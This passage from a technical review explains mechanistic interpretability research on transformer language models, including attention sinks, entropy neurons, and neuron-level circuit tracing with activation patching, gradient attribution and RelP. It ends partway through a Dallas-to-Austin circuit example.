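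Sinks can exist without extreme values, though. Sun and colleagues suppressed the extreme values by changing how the model normalizes the stream, and the sinks remained. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 models to work with a fixed number in place of each normalization divisor. The stream vector at the first token no longer had an unusually large norm, but the share of heads that gave this token at least 30% of their attention fell only from 55.3% to 45.3%.

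In the original GPT-2, the first MLP layer again contributes to the sink. According to *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026), the sink depends on how this layer transforms the position vector, on a learned bias in the queries and on the structure of the key matrices. Disrupting any one of these weakened, removed or moved the sink. Other models lack one or another of these parts but still have sinks, so the mechanism must differ between architectures.

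The LLaMA3 experiment removed a whole MLP layer's output at one token, but studies of image models have narrowed the effect down to individual trigger neurons. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) identifies a small set of "register neurons" in OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. The researchers added an extra token, gave it each register neuron's highest activation, and set these neurons to zero everywhere else. The extreme values and the class token's attention both moved to the new token. Doing the same to an equal number of random neurons did not move the extreme values. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) studied a CLIP model with a different architecture and found fewer than 18 neurons that affected the size of the sink when set to zero.

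### Rescaling what later neurons read

Almost any write to the stream changes its length, and therefore the divisor, even if no value is extreme. Suppose the stream has a length of 4 and A adds a vector of length 3 at a right angle to it. The new length is 5, so after normalization, everything that was there before is 0.8 times the size it would have been without A's write.

When an earlier neuron A lengthens the residual stream, normalization can switch off a later neuron B that doesn't respond to A's write direction. For example, if B is a ReLU neuron with a bias of −1 and an input of 1.2 before the bias, its activation is 0.2. If normalization then scales the input by 0.8, the input falls to 0.96 and B switches off, even though w_A·r_B is zero. Without a bias, B's activation would only shrink to 0.8 times its former value. In a gated neuron with an open gate, both factors would shrink,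 so the activation would fall to roughly 0.64 times its former value.

Baroni and colleagues point out that normalization links each component to almost every later one through the divisor. A calculation that holds the divisor constant omits all these links.

The final normalization has the same effect on the logits. In the earlier example, four tokens had logits of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the fourth had a probability of 0.64. If a neuron lengthens the stream as above without otherwise changing the logits, they become 0.8, 1.6, 2.4 and 3.2. The order of the tokens stays the same, but the fourth token's probability falls to 0.57, so the model makes the same prediction with less confidence.

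### Entropy neurons

In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found neurons that work this way in the last layer of several language models. Other researchers had already named them entropy neurons, after the measure of how evenly a model spreads probability over tokens. They have unusually long write directions but small direct effects on the logits, which is odd because training normally penalizes large weights.

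Stolfo and colleagues explained the small effects with a singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix. This splits the stream into perpendicular directions and gives each a singular value, which measures how strongly the matrix amplifies it. In GPT-2 small, the values drop almost to zero at around the 755th of the 768 directions. The researchers call the last dozen or so directions an effective null space, because writing to them can lengthen the stream while hardly changing the logits. The entropy neurons write almost entirely into this space.

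To test whether the neurons act through normalization, the researchers chose six entropy neurons and 100 random neurons in GPT-2 small. They set each neuron to its average activation on 25,600 tokens of web text and measured the change in the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token. They did this once with the final divisor free to change and once with it frozen at its original value. For the random neurons, the two measurements did not differ significantly. For the entropy neurons, freezing the divisor made the effect much smaller, in some cases only a small fraction of the total.

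The part of an entropy neuron's effect that passes through the normalization divisor is an indirect effect by the usual causal definitions, but it doesn't activate any later neuron. Entropy neurons are in the last layer, so only the final normalization and the unembedding come after them. They change the logits mainly by rescaling what other components wrote. For a neuron in an earlier layer, the gap between the total effect and a direct effect calculated with a constant divisor can include both the responses of later neurons and this final rescaling. An experimenter who wants to attribute the gap to a chain of neurons has to separate the two.

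An entropy neuron can still be at the end of a chain. In GPT-2 small, neuron 2378 of the last layer becomes more active when a passage repeats earlier text. The model is usually very confident there, because induction heads find the earlier occurrence and copy what came next. Stolfo and colleagues repeated passages of 100 tokens and capped the neuron's activation at its average in the first copy, which reduced entropy in the second copy by up to 70%. When they instead made one induction head attend only to the first token, the neuron's activation dropped considerably, and doing the same to two more brought it close to its level in the first copy. So the induction heads raise the neuron's activation, which then reduces the confidence that the repetition produces. In ordinary text, the neuron slightly increases the loss when the model is right but prevents large losses when the model is confidently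 wrong.

Stolfo and colleagues estimated that the normalization route carries about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma. The estimate is one minus the ratio of the effect measured with the normalization divisor frozen to the total effect. Both effects are averages of absolute changes in loss, so the percentages show only roughly how the signed effect divides between normalization and other routes.

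Baroni and colleagues ablated entropy neurons in GPT-2 medium and in a version that replaced normalization with fixed divisors. Ablating any of the top three increased the loss in the original but had no effect in the modified version. This fits Stolfo and colleagues' account, although fine-tuning alone weakened the neurons in a control model that kept its normalization. The model with fixed divisors was also overconfident, with an average entropy of 2.53 compared with 2.86 in the original. Baroni and colleagues suspect that disabling the entropy neurons is only part of the reason.

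They also measured the error from treating the divisor as constant. For each attention head in GPT-2 small, they calculated the direct effect on the correct token's logit twice, once with the original divisor and once with the divisor recalculated after removing the head's output. The two results differed by 49% of the average size of the effect. In the model with fixed divisors, the difference was zero. But gradient-based estimates of patching effects were no more accurate in that model, so their errors must come mainly from other nonlinearities.

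### Small singular values and leading candidates

*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) shows that a write to the "null space" can affect predictions without changing the divisor. In ten models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, Xu took the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values and replaced the final stream's component in them with an average. He compared this with equally long changes in random directions. With the divisor frozen, the changes in the weakest directions moved the logits less than the random changes did, but on average they altered the predicted probabilities several times as much.

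This is because a singular value counts every token in the vocabulary equally, whereas a prediction usually depends on a few. After "She poured the milk into the", the leading candidates might be "cup" and "glass". If most tokens hardly differ along a direction, its singular value will be small, even if these two tokens differ along it. Xu found that the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values accounted for several times their proportional share of the squared difference between the two leading tokens' unembedding vectors. A minority of texts accounted for most of the extra loss.

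In further tests on other positions, on code and on instruction-tuned models, Xu compared the results with the divisor frozen and recalculated. Measured relative to random changes, the effect on the prediction was 1.00 to 1.21 times as large with the divisor recalculated as with it frozen, so most of the effect did not depend on rescaling. These results are compatible with the findings on entropy neurons, because Xu replaced everything in these directions, not only what a few neurons had written. But they mean that a neuron can write in these directions and still have a direct effect that matters, which may help explain why normalization accounts for less than half of the entropy neurons' effect in Pythia and Gemma.

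A direct effect might also explain a result in *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), which gave models prompts that conflicted with the knowledge stored in their weights. Ablating entropy neurons made the models switch between relying on the prompt and relying on stored knowledge more often than ablating any of 100 random sets of neurons did. Rescaling the logits can't by itself change which token ranks first, apart from small shifts due to constant bias terms. So if the models were choosing their top-ranked tokens, the entropy neurons must have done more than adjust confidence.

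## Ranking trigger neurons by inner products

Path patching can test whether one neuron acts through another, but the experimenter has to choose the pair first. Llama-7B has about 350,000 MLP neurons, so ablating each one separately would take about 350,000 runs per prompt, and testing pairs would take far more. Yu and Ananiadou instead ranked all the neurons using the activations from a single run. They first scored how much each neuron directly raises the answer's probability, and named the highest-scoring ones "value neurons". They then looked for earlier neurons whose output vectors have high inner products with the value neurons' input weights. They named these candidate triggers "query neurons".

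They tested the method on Llama-7B and GPT2-large, which has 36 layers of 5,120 MLP neurons each. The prompts came from the trivia dataset TriviaQA and had six kinds of answer: colours, months, numbers, languages, capitals and countries. They kept only prompts for which the correct token was among the model's top ten predictions and ranked above every other word of its kind. This left 1,350 prompts for GPT2-large and 3,141 for Llama-7B. Even for these, the correct token's average probability was only 7.1% in GPT2-large and 21.5% in Llama-7B.

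### Scoring value neurons

Let h be the stream just before an MLP layer adds its output, and let p(t | x) be the probability of the answer token t when the logit lens is applied to a vector x. The score of a neuron in that layer is

log p(t | h + a·w) − log p(t | h)

For an attention neuron, h is the stream before the attention layer adds its output. Yu and Ananiadou wanted a score that depends on what is already in the stream and is roughly additive when several neurons write to it together. An increase in log probability meets both conditions better than the alternatives they considered.

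The choice of logarithm affects which layers rank highest. Suppose two neurons each raise the answer's logit by 2 relative to all other tokens. One writes at a layer where the answer has a probability of 0.03 and raises it to 0.20. The other writes later and raises the probability from 0.64 to 0.93. The later neuron causes the larger increase in probability, but the earlier one causes the larger increase in log probability (1.8 compared with 0.4). In Llama-7B, the neurons that ranked highest by increase in probability were all in layers 23 to 31, whereas ranking by log probability also picked out neurons as early as layer 17. (Layer numbers in this section start from 0.)

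Yu and Ananiadou compared the score with seven alternatives. With each method, they chose ten MLP neurons per sentence, set those neurons' parameters to zero and ran the model again. The table gives the answer's average probability for four of the eight methods.

| How the ten neurons were chosen | GPT2-large | Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No neurons removed | 7.1% | 21.5% |
| Increase in log probability | 3.4% | 9.2% |
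| Increase in probability | 3.7% | 10.0% |
| Answer's rank in the neuron's token list | 5.8% | 18.1% |
| Activation × length of write direction | 8.1% | 22.6% |

Removing the neurons that wrote the longest vectors slightly raised the answer's probability, so writing a long vector is not enough to make a neuron important for the answer. Log probability has only a small advantage over plain probability.

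The score only approximates a direct effect because it uses the residual stream at the neuron's own layer instead of at the final layer. A neuron in layer 17 gets the score it would have if the model ended there. If later layers add a lot to the logits of competing tokens, the neuron's output may change the final probability by a very different amount. *Back Attention* (2025) uses the same formula to find important neurons in a study of multi-step reasoning. *NEAT* (2025) uses "log-probability increase" to mean the change in log probability when a neuron is ablated, which is a total effect and can therefore also be large for a neuron that only triggers other neurons.

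### Scoring query neurons

For an MLP value neuron, the query score equals A's contribution in the link formula, a_A(w_A·r_B). Yu and Ananiadou leave out B's activation function because they say it usually doesn't change which earlier components contribute most. *ACE* (2025) later reused the score to choose neurons when editing facts that a model has to combine.

The main experiment, however, used attention neurons as the targets. If r_n is the read direction of attention neuron n, an MLP neuron A that writes at position i contributes the following to n at the last position q:

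a_A(i) × α_h(q,i) × (w_A·r_n)

Multiplying this by n's write direction and summing over all the neurons in the head gives the copying formula from the previous section. An attention neuron has no activation function or gate, so the contributions add up exactly if the attention weights and normalization divisors are held constant.

For each sentence, Yu and Ananiadou took the 200 highest-scoring attention value neurons. They then scored each MLP neuron by a weighted sum of the inner products between the attention neurons' read directions and what the MLP neuron wrote at every position. The 1,000 highest-scoring MLP neurons make up about 0.5% of all MLP neurons in GPT2-large and 0.3% in Llama-7B.

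### What happened when the neurons were removed

Removing the 1,000 query neurons reduced the answer's probability by an average of 95% in both models. Across the kinds of answer, the reduction ranged from 88% for months to 99% for capitals, both in GPT2-large. Removing 1,000 random neurons reduced the probability by only 1.1%.

Removing the 200 attention value neurons and the top 100 MLP value neurons reduced the probability by 99.2% in GPT2-large and 99.6% in Llama-7B, compared with 0.14% for 300 random neurons. (An appendix gives slightly lower figures for the value neurons, 98.7% and 97.1%.)

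Neurons outside these 300 also contribute to the answer. For languages in GPT2-large, the positive scores of all MLP neurons add up to 70.1, but the negative scores cancel them almost completely. The top 100 account for only 4.2 of the 70.1. In the attention layers, the positive scores add up to 28.8, and the total including negative scores is 7.3. The top 200 account for 5.7 of the 28.8. If scores were exactly additive, removing the 300 neurons would lower the log probability by 9.9, more than the net contribution of all neurons. The ablation is so damaging partly because it leaves the neurons with negative scores in place. Removing a small group can therefore have a large effect even if the group doesn't hold most of the information about the answer.

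The query neurons varied more from sentence to sentence than the value neurons. Yu and Ananiadou called a neuron shared if it ranked among the top 300 on more than half the sentences with one kind of answer. In GPT2-large, 27.6% of value neurons and 15.7% of query neurons were shared. In Llama-7B, the figures were 14.1% and 5.2%.

### The proposed chain

To find which layers trigger the value neurons, Yu and Ananiadou also ranked whole layers by the inner products of their outputs with the value neurons' read directions. For the 100 MLP value neurons, middle and later attention layers generally ranked high. Several of these layers also contribute directly to the answer, so their neurons appear to both activate value neurons and help produce the answer themselves. For the 200 attention value neurons, MLP layers usually ranked higher than attention layers. From these rankings, they proposed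 a chain in which shallow and middle MLP neurons activate later attention neurons, which then activate deep MLP neurons.

The project page gives an example with the prompt "Tim Duncan plays the sport of", where the model's tokenizer splits the surname into "Dun" and "can". According to Yu and Ananiadou, neuron 5005 in MLP layer 5 is active at "can" and helps activate neuron 112 of head 15 in attention layer 15. This attention neuron brings the information to the last token, where it helps activate neuron 1674 in MLP layer 22. That neuron promotes "basketball", but also "jazz" and "rock". The researchers suspect that earlier attention layers had already brought the first name and the start of the surname to "can", but they did not check this.

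The layer rankings fit this order only roughly. When the answer was a number, the top three sources of input to the MLP value neurons were all MLP layers in both models, so for these answers, links from MLP to MLP may matter as much as links from attention to MLP. The chain also starts in different places in the two models. In GPT2-large, the first MLP layer ranked highest as a source for the attention value neurons for every kind of answer. In Llama-7B, the highest-ranked layer was between 14 and 24, depending on the kind of answer, and layer 24 is three-quarters of the way through the model.

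Yu and Ananiadou also counted how many of the top 1,000 query neurons were not among the top 1,000 value neurons. The number of these query-only neurons begins to fall about 60% of the way through both models. The ranking method would produce some of this decline. An MLP neuron can activate attention neurons only in later layers, and in Llama-7B many of the most important attention layers are between 16 and 25. An MLP neuron in layer 23 can't reach most of them, whatever its write direction. The ranking also left out links from MLP neurons to later MLP neurons, so the decline doesn't show that deep MLP neurons rarely trigger anything. Counts by depth in 2026 models use other criteria.

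Most value neurons had readable token lists related to the answer, but only a few query neurons did. In the example, the layer 5 neuron's list includes "basketball" and "NBA", but Yu and Ananiadou note that most query neurons become readable only after an attention head has transformed what they write. One would expect this of triggers, so a search for neurons with answer-related token lists would miss most query neurons.

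### Does the effect pass through the value neurons?

The ablation shows that the answer depends on the query neurons, but it does not show that their effect passes through the value neurons used to rank them. Suppose an attention value neuron has an activation of 2.0, of which the query neurons contribute 0.2. Removing only this contribution would leave the activation at 1.8. If ordinary ablation of the query neurons still removed nearly all of the answer's probability, most of the effect would have to reach the answer by other paths. Yu and Ananiadou measured the effect on the answer, but they did not report how much the value neurons' activations fell. They also did not test the effect of removing only the query neurons' contributions to those value neurons.

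One possible route is through attention weights. The inner products treat these as fixed, but removing neurons at "can" could make a later head attend to a different position. Earlier experiments by Yu and Ananiadou on a 16-layer model suggest that such effects can be important. For the prompt "The capital of France is", they subtracted each earlier layer's output from the stream at "France" and recalculated what the last attention layer copied from there. When they also recalculated the attention weights, nearly every earlier output affected the lead of "Paris" over "London". When they kept the weights fixed, the original embedding of "France" mattered much more than anything else. On this one prompt, most earlier layers seem to have influenced what the last attention layer wrote mainly by changing the attention weights.

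The ranking also favours neurons that raise later activations over those that lower them. In the same 16-layer model, Yu and Ananiadou separated the MLP neurons active on 1,000 sentences into those that helped the prediction and those that hurt it. Earlier attention layers tended to strengthen the helpful neurons, and earlier MLP layers tended to weaken or reverse the unhelpful ones. An earlier neuron that supports the answer by suppressing an unhelpful neuron has a negative inner product with that neuron, and ranking by the largest inner products with helpful neurons would miss it.

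A query neuron might also activate a value neuron through components between them, such as a middle-layer neuron, even if the query neuron's own output is poorly aligned with the value neuron's read direction. Some of the 1,000 query neurons are also value neurons, and those active at the last token could affect the answer directly. The query score also ignores one of the two read directions of each gated MLP value neuron in Llama-7B.

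The comparison with random neurons doesn't rule out any of these routes. Yu and Ananiadou do not state which layers the random neurons came from, or whether they were as active as the query neurons. A neuron needs a sizeable output to get a high query score, whereas a typical random neuron may output very little on a given prompt, so removing it would have little effect. The ten-neuron comparison is somewhat reassuring, because removing the neurons with the largest outputs did not harm the answer. But those ten neurons were chosen from the whole model, and removing 1,000 active neurons from the query neurons' layers could be much more disruptive.

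A stronger control would use neurons from the same layers with equally large writes but small inner products with the value neurons. It would also help to test whether the query neurons for one kind of answer matter for unrelated answers. The researchers reported such a test only for attention heads. Removing the top 1% of heads for a kind of answer reduced the probability of those answers by 53.3% in GPT2-large and 48.2% in Llama-7B, but reduced the probability of unrelated answers by only 9.5% and 8.7%.

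### Following a chain through arithmetic

In *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis*, Yu and Ananiadou (2024) came closer to testing the links themselves by removing an earlier component and measuring how the activations of later neurons changed. They first zeroed each of Llama-7B's 1,024 attention heads in turn on 1,600 two-digit arithmetic problems. Most heads made little difference, but removing head 22 in layer 17 reduced accuracy on addition from 96.8% to 42.9%, and removing head 19 in layer 14 reduced accuracy on division from 51.4% to 13.8%.

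They then calculated every neuron's value score with and without the head, and picked the neurons whose scores fell most. For "3+5=", three of the most affected neurons had token lists containing words for eight:

| MLP neuron | Activation with head 22 | Activation without it |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 19, neuron 5769 | 3.79 | 1.28 |
| Layer 25, neuron 7164 | 8.44 | 2.08 |
| Layer 28, neuron 3696 | 6.21 | 0.95 |

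These figures show that the neurons depend on the head, although some of the dependence may pass through components in between. To check that the neurons matter, the researchers picked the 99 most affected neurons for each one-digit addition and subtraction problem. Removing them reduced accuracy by 100%, whereas removing all the other MLP neurons in layers 17 to 31 reduced it by only 3.9%. For division, however, removing the other neurons reduced accuracy by 48.7%.

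The earlier neurons in the table also seem to affect the later ones. The write direction of the layer 19 neuron has large inner products with the read directions of the other two, and the write direction of the layer 25 neuron has a large inner product with the read direction of the layer 28 neuron. All three also promote the answer directly, so the layer 19 and layer 25 neurons would be both triggers and writers.

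To test whether such links exist on other problems, Yu and Ananiadou removed the neuron in the lowest layer of the selected group and measured how much the activations of the important neurons fell:

| Problems | Fall among the top 99 | Fall among the top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B, one-digit addition and subtraction | 15.8% | 4.4% |
| Llama-7B, one-digit division | 1.3% | 7.0% |
| GPT-J, two-digit subtraction | 1.9% | 1.9% |

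This is more direct evidence of activation than a fall in the answer's probability, because the researchers measured the later neurons themselves. A fall of 15.8% from removing a single neuron is substantial. The much smaller effects for division and in GPT-J, an older open model, are harder to interpret because the researchers did not report the effect of removing an equally active neuron from the same layer. They still concluded that deep neurons reinforce each other in all three cases.

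Fine-tuning provided some further evidence that the layer 19 neuron helps activate the layer 25 neuron. Yu and Ananiadou trained several versions of Llama-7B on arithmetic with LoRA, a method that adds small trainable matrices to a model, and put the matrices in a different attention layer each time. Training attention layer 19 can change the input to the layer 19 MLP neuron, but training attention layer 20 can't, because that layer comes after the neuron. On "3+5=", the layer 19 neuron had an activation of 5.1 when attention layer 19 was trained. When attention layer 20 was trained instead, its activation was 3.8, the same as in the original model. The layer 25 neuron reached 13.9 in the first version but only 9.7 in the second, which they attribute to the missing boost from the layer 19 neuron. This fits the proposed link, but the two versions were trained separately and may also differ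 in other ways.

To find the start of the chain, Yu and Ananiadou looked for shallow neurons at the tokens "3" and "5" whose outputs, once transformed by an attention layer, matched the read direction of the layer 19 neuron. The token list of neuron 4072 in layer 12 begins with "rd", "quarters" and "PO". After attention layer 15 transforms the neuron's output, the list includes "three", "3" and "triple". They call such neurons "hidden-interpretable".

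They then searched layers 0 to 15 for neurons whose transformed token lists contained at least two words or symbols related to numbers or operations. Removing these 1,953 neurons reduced accuracy on one-digit addition and subtraction by 53.9%, compared with 2.6% for the same number of random neurons from the same layers. The random neurons were not matched for how active they were. The search selected neurons by the meaning of their transformed writes, without checking whether any particular head carried those writes to the last token. The result supports the idea that many shallow neurons carry information about numbers in a form the logit lens can't decode directly, but it doesn't show that these neurons affect the answer by activating the deep neurons in the proposed chain.

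### Arithmetic neurons in newer models

More recent work on arithmetic has relied less on inner products with single neurons. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, studied Llama-3-8B and two smaller Llama models on the same calculations written as equations, Python code and word problems. They used gradients to choose 2,000 candidate neurons per layer, then patched each candidate's activation at the last token to measure its total effect. This procedure can find a neuron that acts only through later neurons, but it doesn't distinguish triggers from writers. They also tested only the last token and, in Llama-3-8B, only layers 16 and above, so they could not have found shallow triggers like those in the 2024 study.

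Many of the same neurons ranked highly in all three formats. When the researchers kept only about 100 to 500 of these shared neurons per layer and set all other MLP neurons in the late layers to their averages, the model retained nearly all of its performance on addition and subtraction. Random groups of the same size did worse. Multiplication and division needed more neurons.

The researchers then took calculations that the model got right in one format but wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Using about the top 50 neurons per layer from each format, this corrected more than 97% of failures on addition and subtraction and 80–85% on multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the model fails mostly because it activates a shared set of neurons incorrectly,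 not because it uses a different set for each format.

If that is right, the failures must come from the inputs these neurons receive from earlier components, since the neurons' weights are the same in both runs. But the experiment may show only that neurons that raise the right answer's logit in one run also raise it in another when forced to the same activations, whatever caused the original mistake. The researchers also replaced activations in many layers at once, which overrode any links between the shared neurons, so they could not tell which ones activate others.

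*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) compares two other ways of finding arithmetic neurons. In earlier work it describes, Feucht and colleagues (2026) found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that the model uses for ordinary addition and for questions about hours, months and weekdays. They trained a search procedure to find directions in the residual stream that causally affect the answer, then chose neurons whose write directions aligned with those directions. Like the query score, this method matches directions, but the researchers had already tested the target directions by intervention.

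A gradient-based ranking takes less compute, estimating each neuron's effect on the prediction from one forward and one backward pass. It recovered 17 of the 28 reference neurons for addition, 20 of 26 for hours, 13 of 16 for months and 14 of 15 for weekdays. The gradient includes effects that pass through later layers, so the ranking can find triggers as well as writers. It is also subject to the errors in gradient estimates described earlier, but the comparison doesn't show whether those errors explain the neurons it missed.

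## Tracing a chain on a single prompt

Ranking by inner products finds one link at a time, and only after the researcher has chosen the later neurons. To recover a whole chain, researchers start from the output on one prompt and work backwards. They score every neuron for its contribution to the output, score the links between the highest-ranking neurons, and delete whatever scores low.

### Activation times gradient

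Let m be the output of interest, such as the difference between two logits. The simplest score for a neuron with activation a is

a × ∂m/∂a

This is the gradient estimate from the earlier worked example, and one backward pass computes it for every neuron at every token. By the chain rule, the slope ∂m/∂a is a sum over all routes from the neuron to the output, where each route contributes the product of the slopes along it. The score therefore measures the effects of triggers as well as writers.

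In attribution patching, researchers use a second prompt for comparison and replace *a* with the difference between the neuron's activations on the two prompts.

The score would equal the neuron's total effect if everything after the neuron were linear, but normalization, for example, is not. Suppose normalization divides the stream by its length. If one neuron has written (3, 0) and another (0, 4), the stream is (3, 4) and its length is 5, so a later component that reads the first entry receives 3/5 = 0.6. Activation times gradient gives the first neuron a score of 0.384 and the second a score of −0.384. Doubling the whole stream would leave the normalized vector unchanged, so the scores of everything in the stream always add up to zero, whatever the later component receives.

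Activation functions also distort the scores. At an input of 2, Swish returns 1.76, but its slope is 1.09, so input times slope gives 2.18. At an input of about −1.28, Swish returns −0.28, but its slope is zero, so everything that contributed to the input gets a score of zero.

Gated neurons add a third problem because they multiply two numbers that both depend on the stream. If the numbers are 2 and 3, the product is 6. The slope with respect to each number is the other number, so each gets a score of 2 × 3 = 6, and the total is 12, twice the product. The doubling repeats at each gated layer, so a route through three of them would be counted eight times.

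### A locally linear copy of the model

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, reduce these distortions by changing the backward pass. They take their rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for explaining the outputs of neural networks. In effect, the rules define a copy of the model that gives the same activations and logits on the prompt under study but has simpler slopes:

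| Step in the model | What the copy does |
|---|---|
| Normalization | Treats the divisor as a constant |
| Swish | Treats the logistic factor σ(z) in z × σ(z) as a constant |
| Attention | Treats the attention weights as constants |
| Gate × second factor | Halves the gradient through each factor |

For Swish at an input of 2, the constant is σ(2) = 0.88, and 2 × 0.88 gives the correct output of 1.76. This constant is the ratio of output to input, not the slope of the curve at that point. In the product of 2 and 3, each factor now gets a score of 3, for a total of 6. In a model without bias terms, such as Llama, the scores of everything that feeds into a component add up to the component's own score.

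The scores are shares of what happened on the prompt, so they can differ from the effects measured by ablation. In the normalization example, the first neuron now gets the full 0.6 and the second gets nothing. But removing the second neuron would raise the later component's input from 0.6 to 1, an effect the scores leave out because the divisor is frozen. The copy doesn't account for thresholds either. For the ReLU neuron in the worked example, it gives an indirect effect of 1.8, the same as the ordinary gradient, while ablation gives 1.5.

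Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the scores with the results of activation patching on 100 pairs of sentences in which the model must choose between two names. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with patching was 0.006 for ordinary gradients and 0.956 for RelP. For attention outputs, RelP's improvement over gradients was smaller. These tests scored the whole output of a layer at each token, not single neurons.

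Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, developed RelP at the same time and were the first to apply it to individual MLP neurons and the links between them. When they tested it on a benchmark for finding circuits of whole heads and MLP layers in Llama 3.1, it had an average error score of 0.08, the same as one of the methods that use ordinary gradients. RelP's advantage therefore seems to depend on the model and the size of the units.

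### Scoring links and paths

The score of a link from neuron A to a later neuron B has the same form as a neuron's score, with B's activation as the target:

link(A→B) = a_A × ∂a_B/∂a_A

The slope again comes from the linear copy. Arora and colleagues also block the gradient through all MLP layers between A and B, to exclude A's effects on B through a third neuron. The gradient still passes through the attention heads between them, so the link includes both A's direct effect on B and the effect of what heads copy from A to B's position.

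For a gated neuron B, the formula has a simple meaning. As before, let g and i be what A adds to the gate's input and to the second factor, and G and I what everything else supplies. Then

link(A→B) = a_B × ½ × [g/(G + g) + i/(I + i)]

The link is therefore B's activation times the average of A's shares in B's two inputs. If A supplies 1 of the gate's total input of 4 and 3 of the second factor's total of 5, its shares are 25% and 60%, so the link is 42.5% of B's activation. Removing A would lower the activation by more than that, 71%, because both factors would shrink at once.

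A path's contribution to the target is the last neuron's contribution multiplied by the shares along the path. If C contributes 2.0 to the target, B accounts for 40% of C's activation and A accounts for 25% of B's, then the path from A through B and C contributes 2.0 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.2. A's score is the sum of the contributions from all its paths, including the direct one. Arora and colleagues rank links by "attribution flow", which for the link from A to B is A's share of B's activation times B's score. It measures how much of the output goes through the link, counting every path from B to the output.

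Since each backward pass gives the links into only one neuron, researchers usually discard weak neurons before they score any links. In a study of state capitals, Arora and colleagues kept neurons whose score was at least 0.5% of the target. After scoring the links, researchers can delete the weak ones, along with any neuron that has no incoming or no outgoing links left.

### Testing circuits on subject-verb agreement

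Arora and colleagues first tested whether the high-scoring neurons account for a simple behaviour, subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should assign a higher probability to "have" than to "has". They used four sentence patterns, some with a second noun that differs in number from the subject. For each pattern, they scored neurons in the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 300 pairs of sentences with singular and plural subjects, then tested the resulting circuits on 40 other pairs.

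A circuit here is a set of neurons at particular token positions, so the same neuron at two positions counts twice. The researchers ran the model with some neurons fixed at their average activations and measured m, the lead of the correct verb's logit over the incorrect one. Write m(all) for the lead in the normal model, m(none) for the lead with every neuron at its average, m(circuit) for the lead when only the circuit's neurons work normally, and m(rest) for the lead when all the others do. Then

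faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(none)] / [m(all) − m(none)]

completeness = [m(rest) − m(none)] / [m(all) − m(none)]

The best faithfulness score is 1, but the best completeness score is 0, despite the name. For example, if the four leads are 4.0, 0.5, 3.8 and 0.7, faithfulness is 0.94 and completeness is 0.06. A circuit can be faithful without being complete if other neurons can do the same job.

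With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, so there are more than two million candidates for a five-word prompt. Attention heads worked normally in all these runs, so the 200 neurons account only for what the MLP layers add to the computation.

Earlier work had suggested that neurons were a poor unit of analysis. Many researchers prefer the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to rebuild a vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. In a much smaller model, Pythia-70M, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues needed about 100 SAE features to explain most of the agreement behaviour, but about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it.

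Arora and colleagues think earlier comparisons were unfair because they used the entries of the MLP layer's output vector instead of neuron activations. Each entry combines contributions from every neuron in the layer. When the researchers used activations, circuits of the same quality were about 100 times smaller. They suggest this is because the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which makes training more likely to align meaningful variables with single neurons. Nothing similar singles out the entries of the output vector.

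They obtained this hundredfold reduction with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several steps between two activations. SAE features still had a slight advantage over neurons. Switching to RelP removed that difference on MLP outputs and reduced the number of backward passes from ten to one.

In a 500-neuron circuit for prompts like "The secretaries near the cars", most of the neurons at "secretaries" and "near" are in the middle layers and respond to whether the noun is singular or plural. Neuron 4140 in layer 17, for example, is active on plural nouns in several languages. At "cars", where the model predicts the verb, the highest-scoring neurons are in the last layers. One of these, neuron 10537 in layer 29, is active before forms of "be" in several languages. This suggests that the chain runs from the middle-layer neurons to the last-layer ones. The neurons at "secretaries"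 can affect the verb only through attention.

The links between neurons have to be tested separately from the neurons' own scores. Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which gave up to 500,000 possible links per sentence, and kept only the strongest links. With about 100,000 links, RelP reached a faithfulness of more than 80%. It did better than integrated gradients, and it did better when they blocked the gradient through the MLP layers between the linked neurons than when they left it open.

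A few hundred neurons may therefore still have far too many links for a person to read. The test also provides little evidence about any one link because, as the researchers describe it, it fixes neurons at their average activations and doesn't cut connections. Deleting a link affects the result only if the neuron at one end has lost all its other incoming or outgoing links. Path patching single links would be a stronger test.

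### From Dallas to Austin

A model could answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" in two steps, first identifying the state as Texas and then its capital as Austin. Anthropic researchers had found these steps in one of their own models, and Arora and colleagues looked for them among the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 50 questions of this kind. Their target was the sum of the five highest logits, and they used no second prompt for comparison.

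Without a second prompt, a neuron that is active on every question can score as highly as one that responds to Dallas. The researchers removed 12 such neurons by hand. For the Dallas question, 257 neurons then passed the threshold. From these they picked 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed meaningful, and sorted them into six groups:

| Group | Neurons | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | 0, 5 |
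| State | 6 | 0, 2, 4, 19, 21 |
| Capital | 6 | 3, 4, 13, 16, 19, 20 |
| Texas | 2 | 6, 21 |
| "Say a capital" | 4 | 17, 21, 23 |
| "Say Austin" | 3 | 30, 31 |

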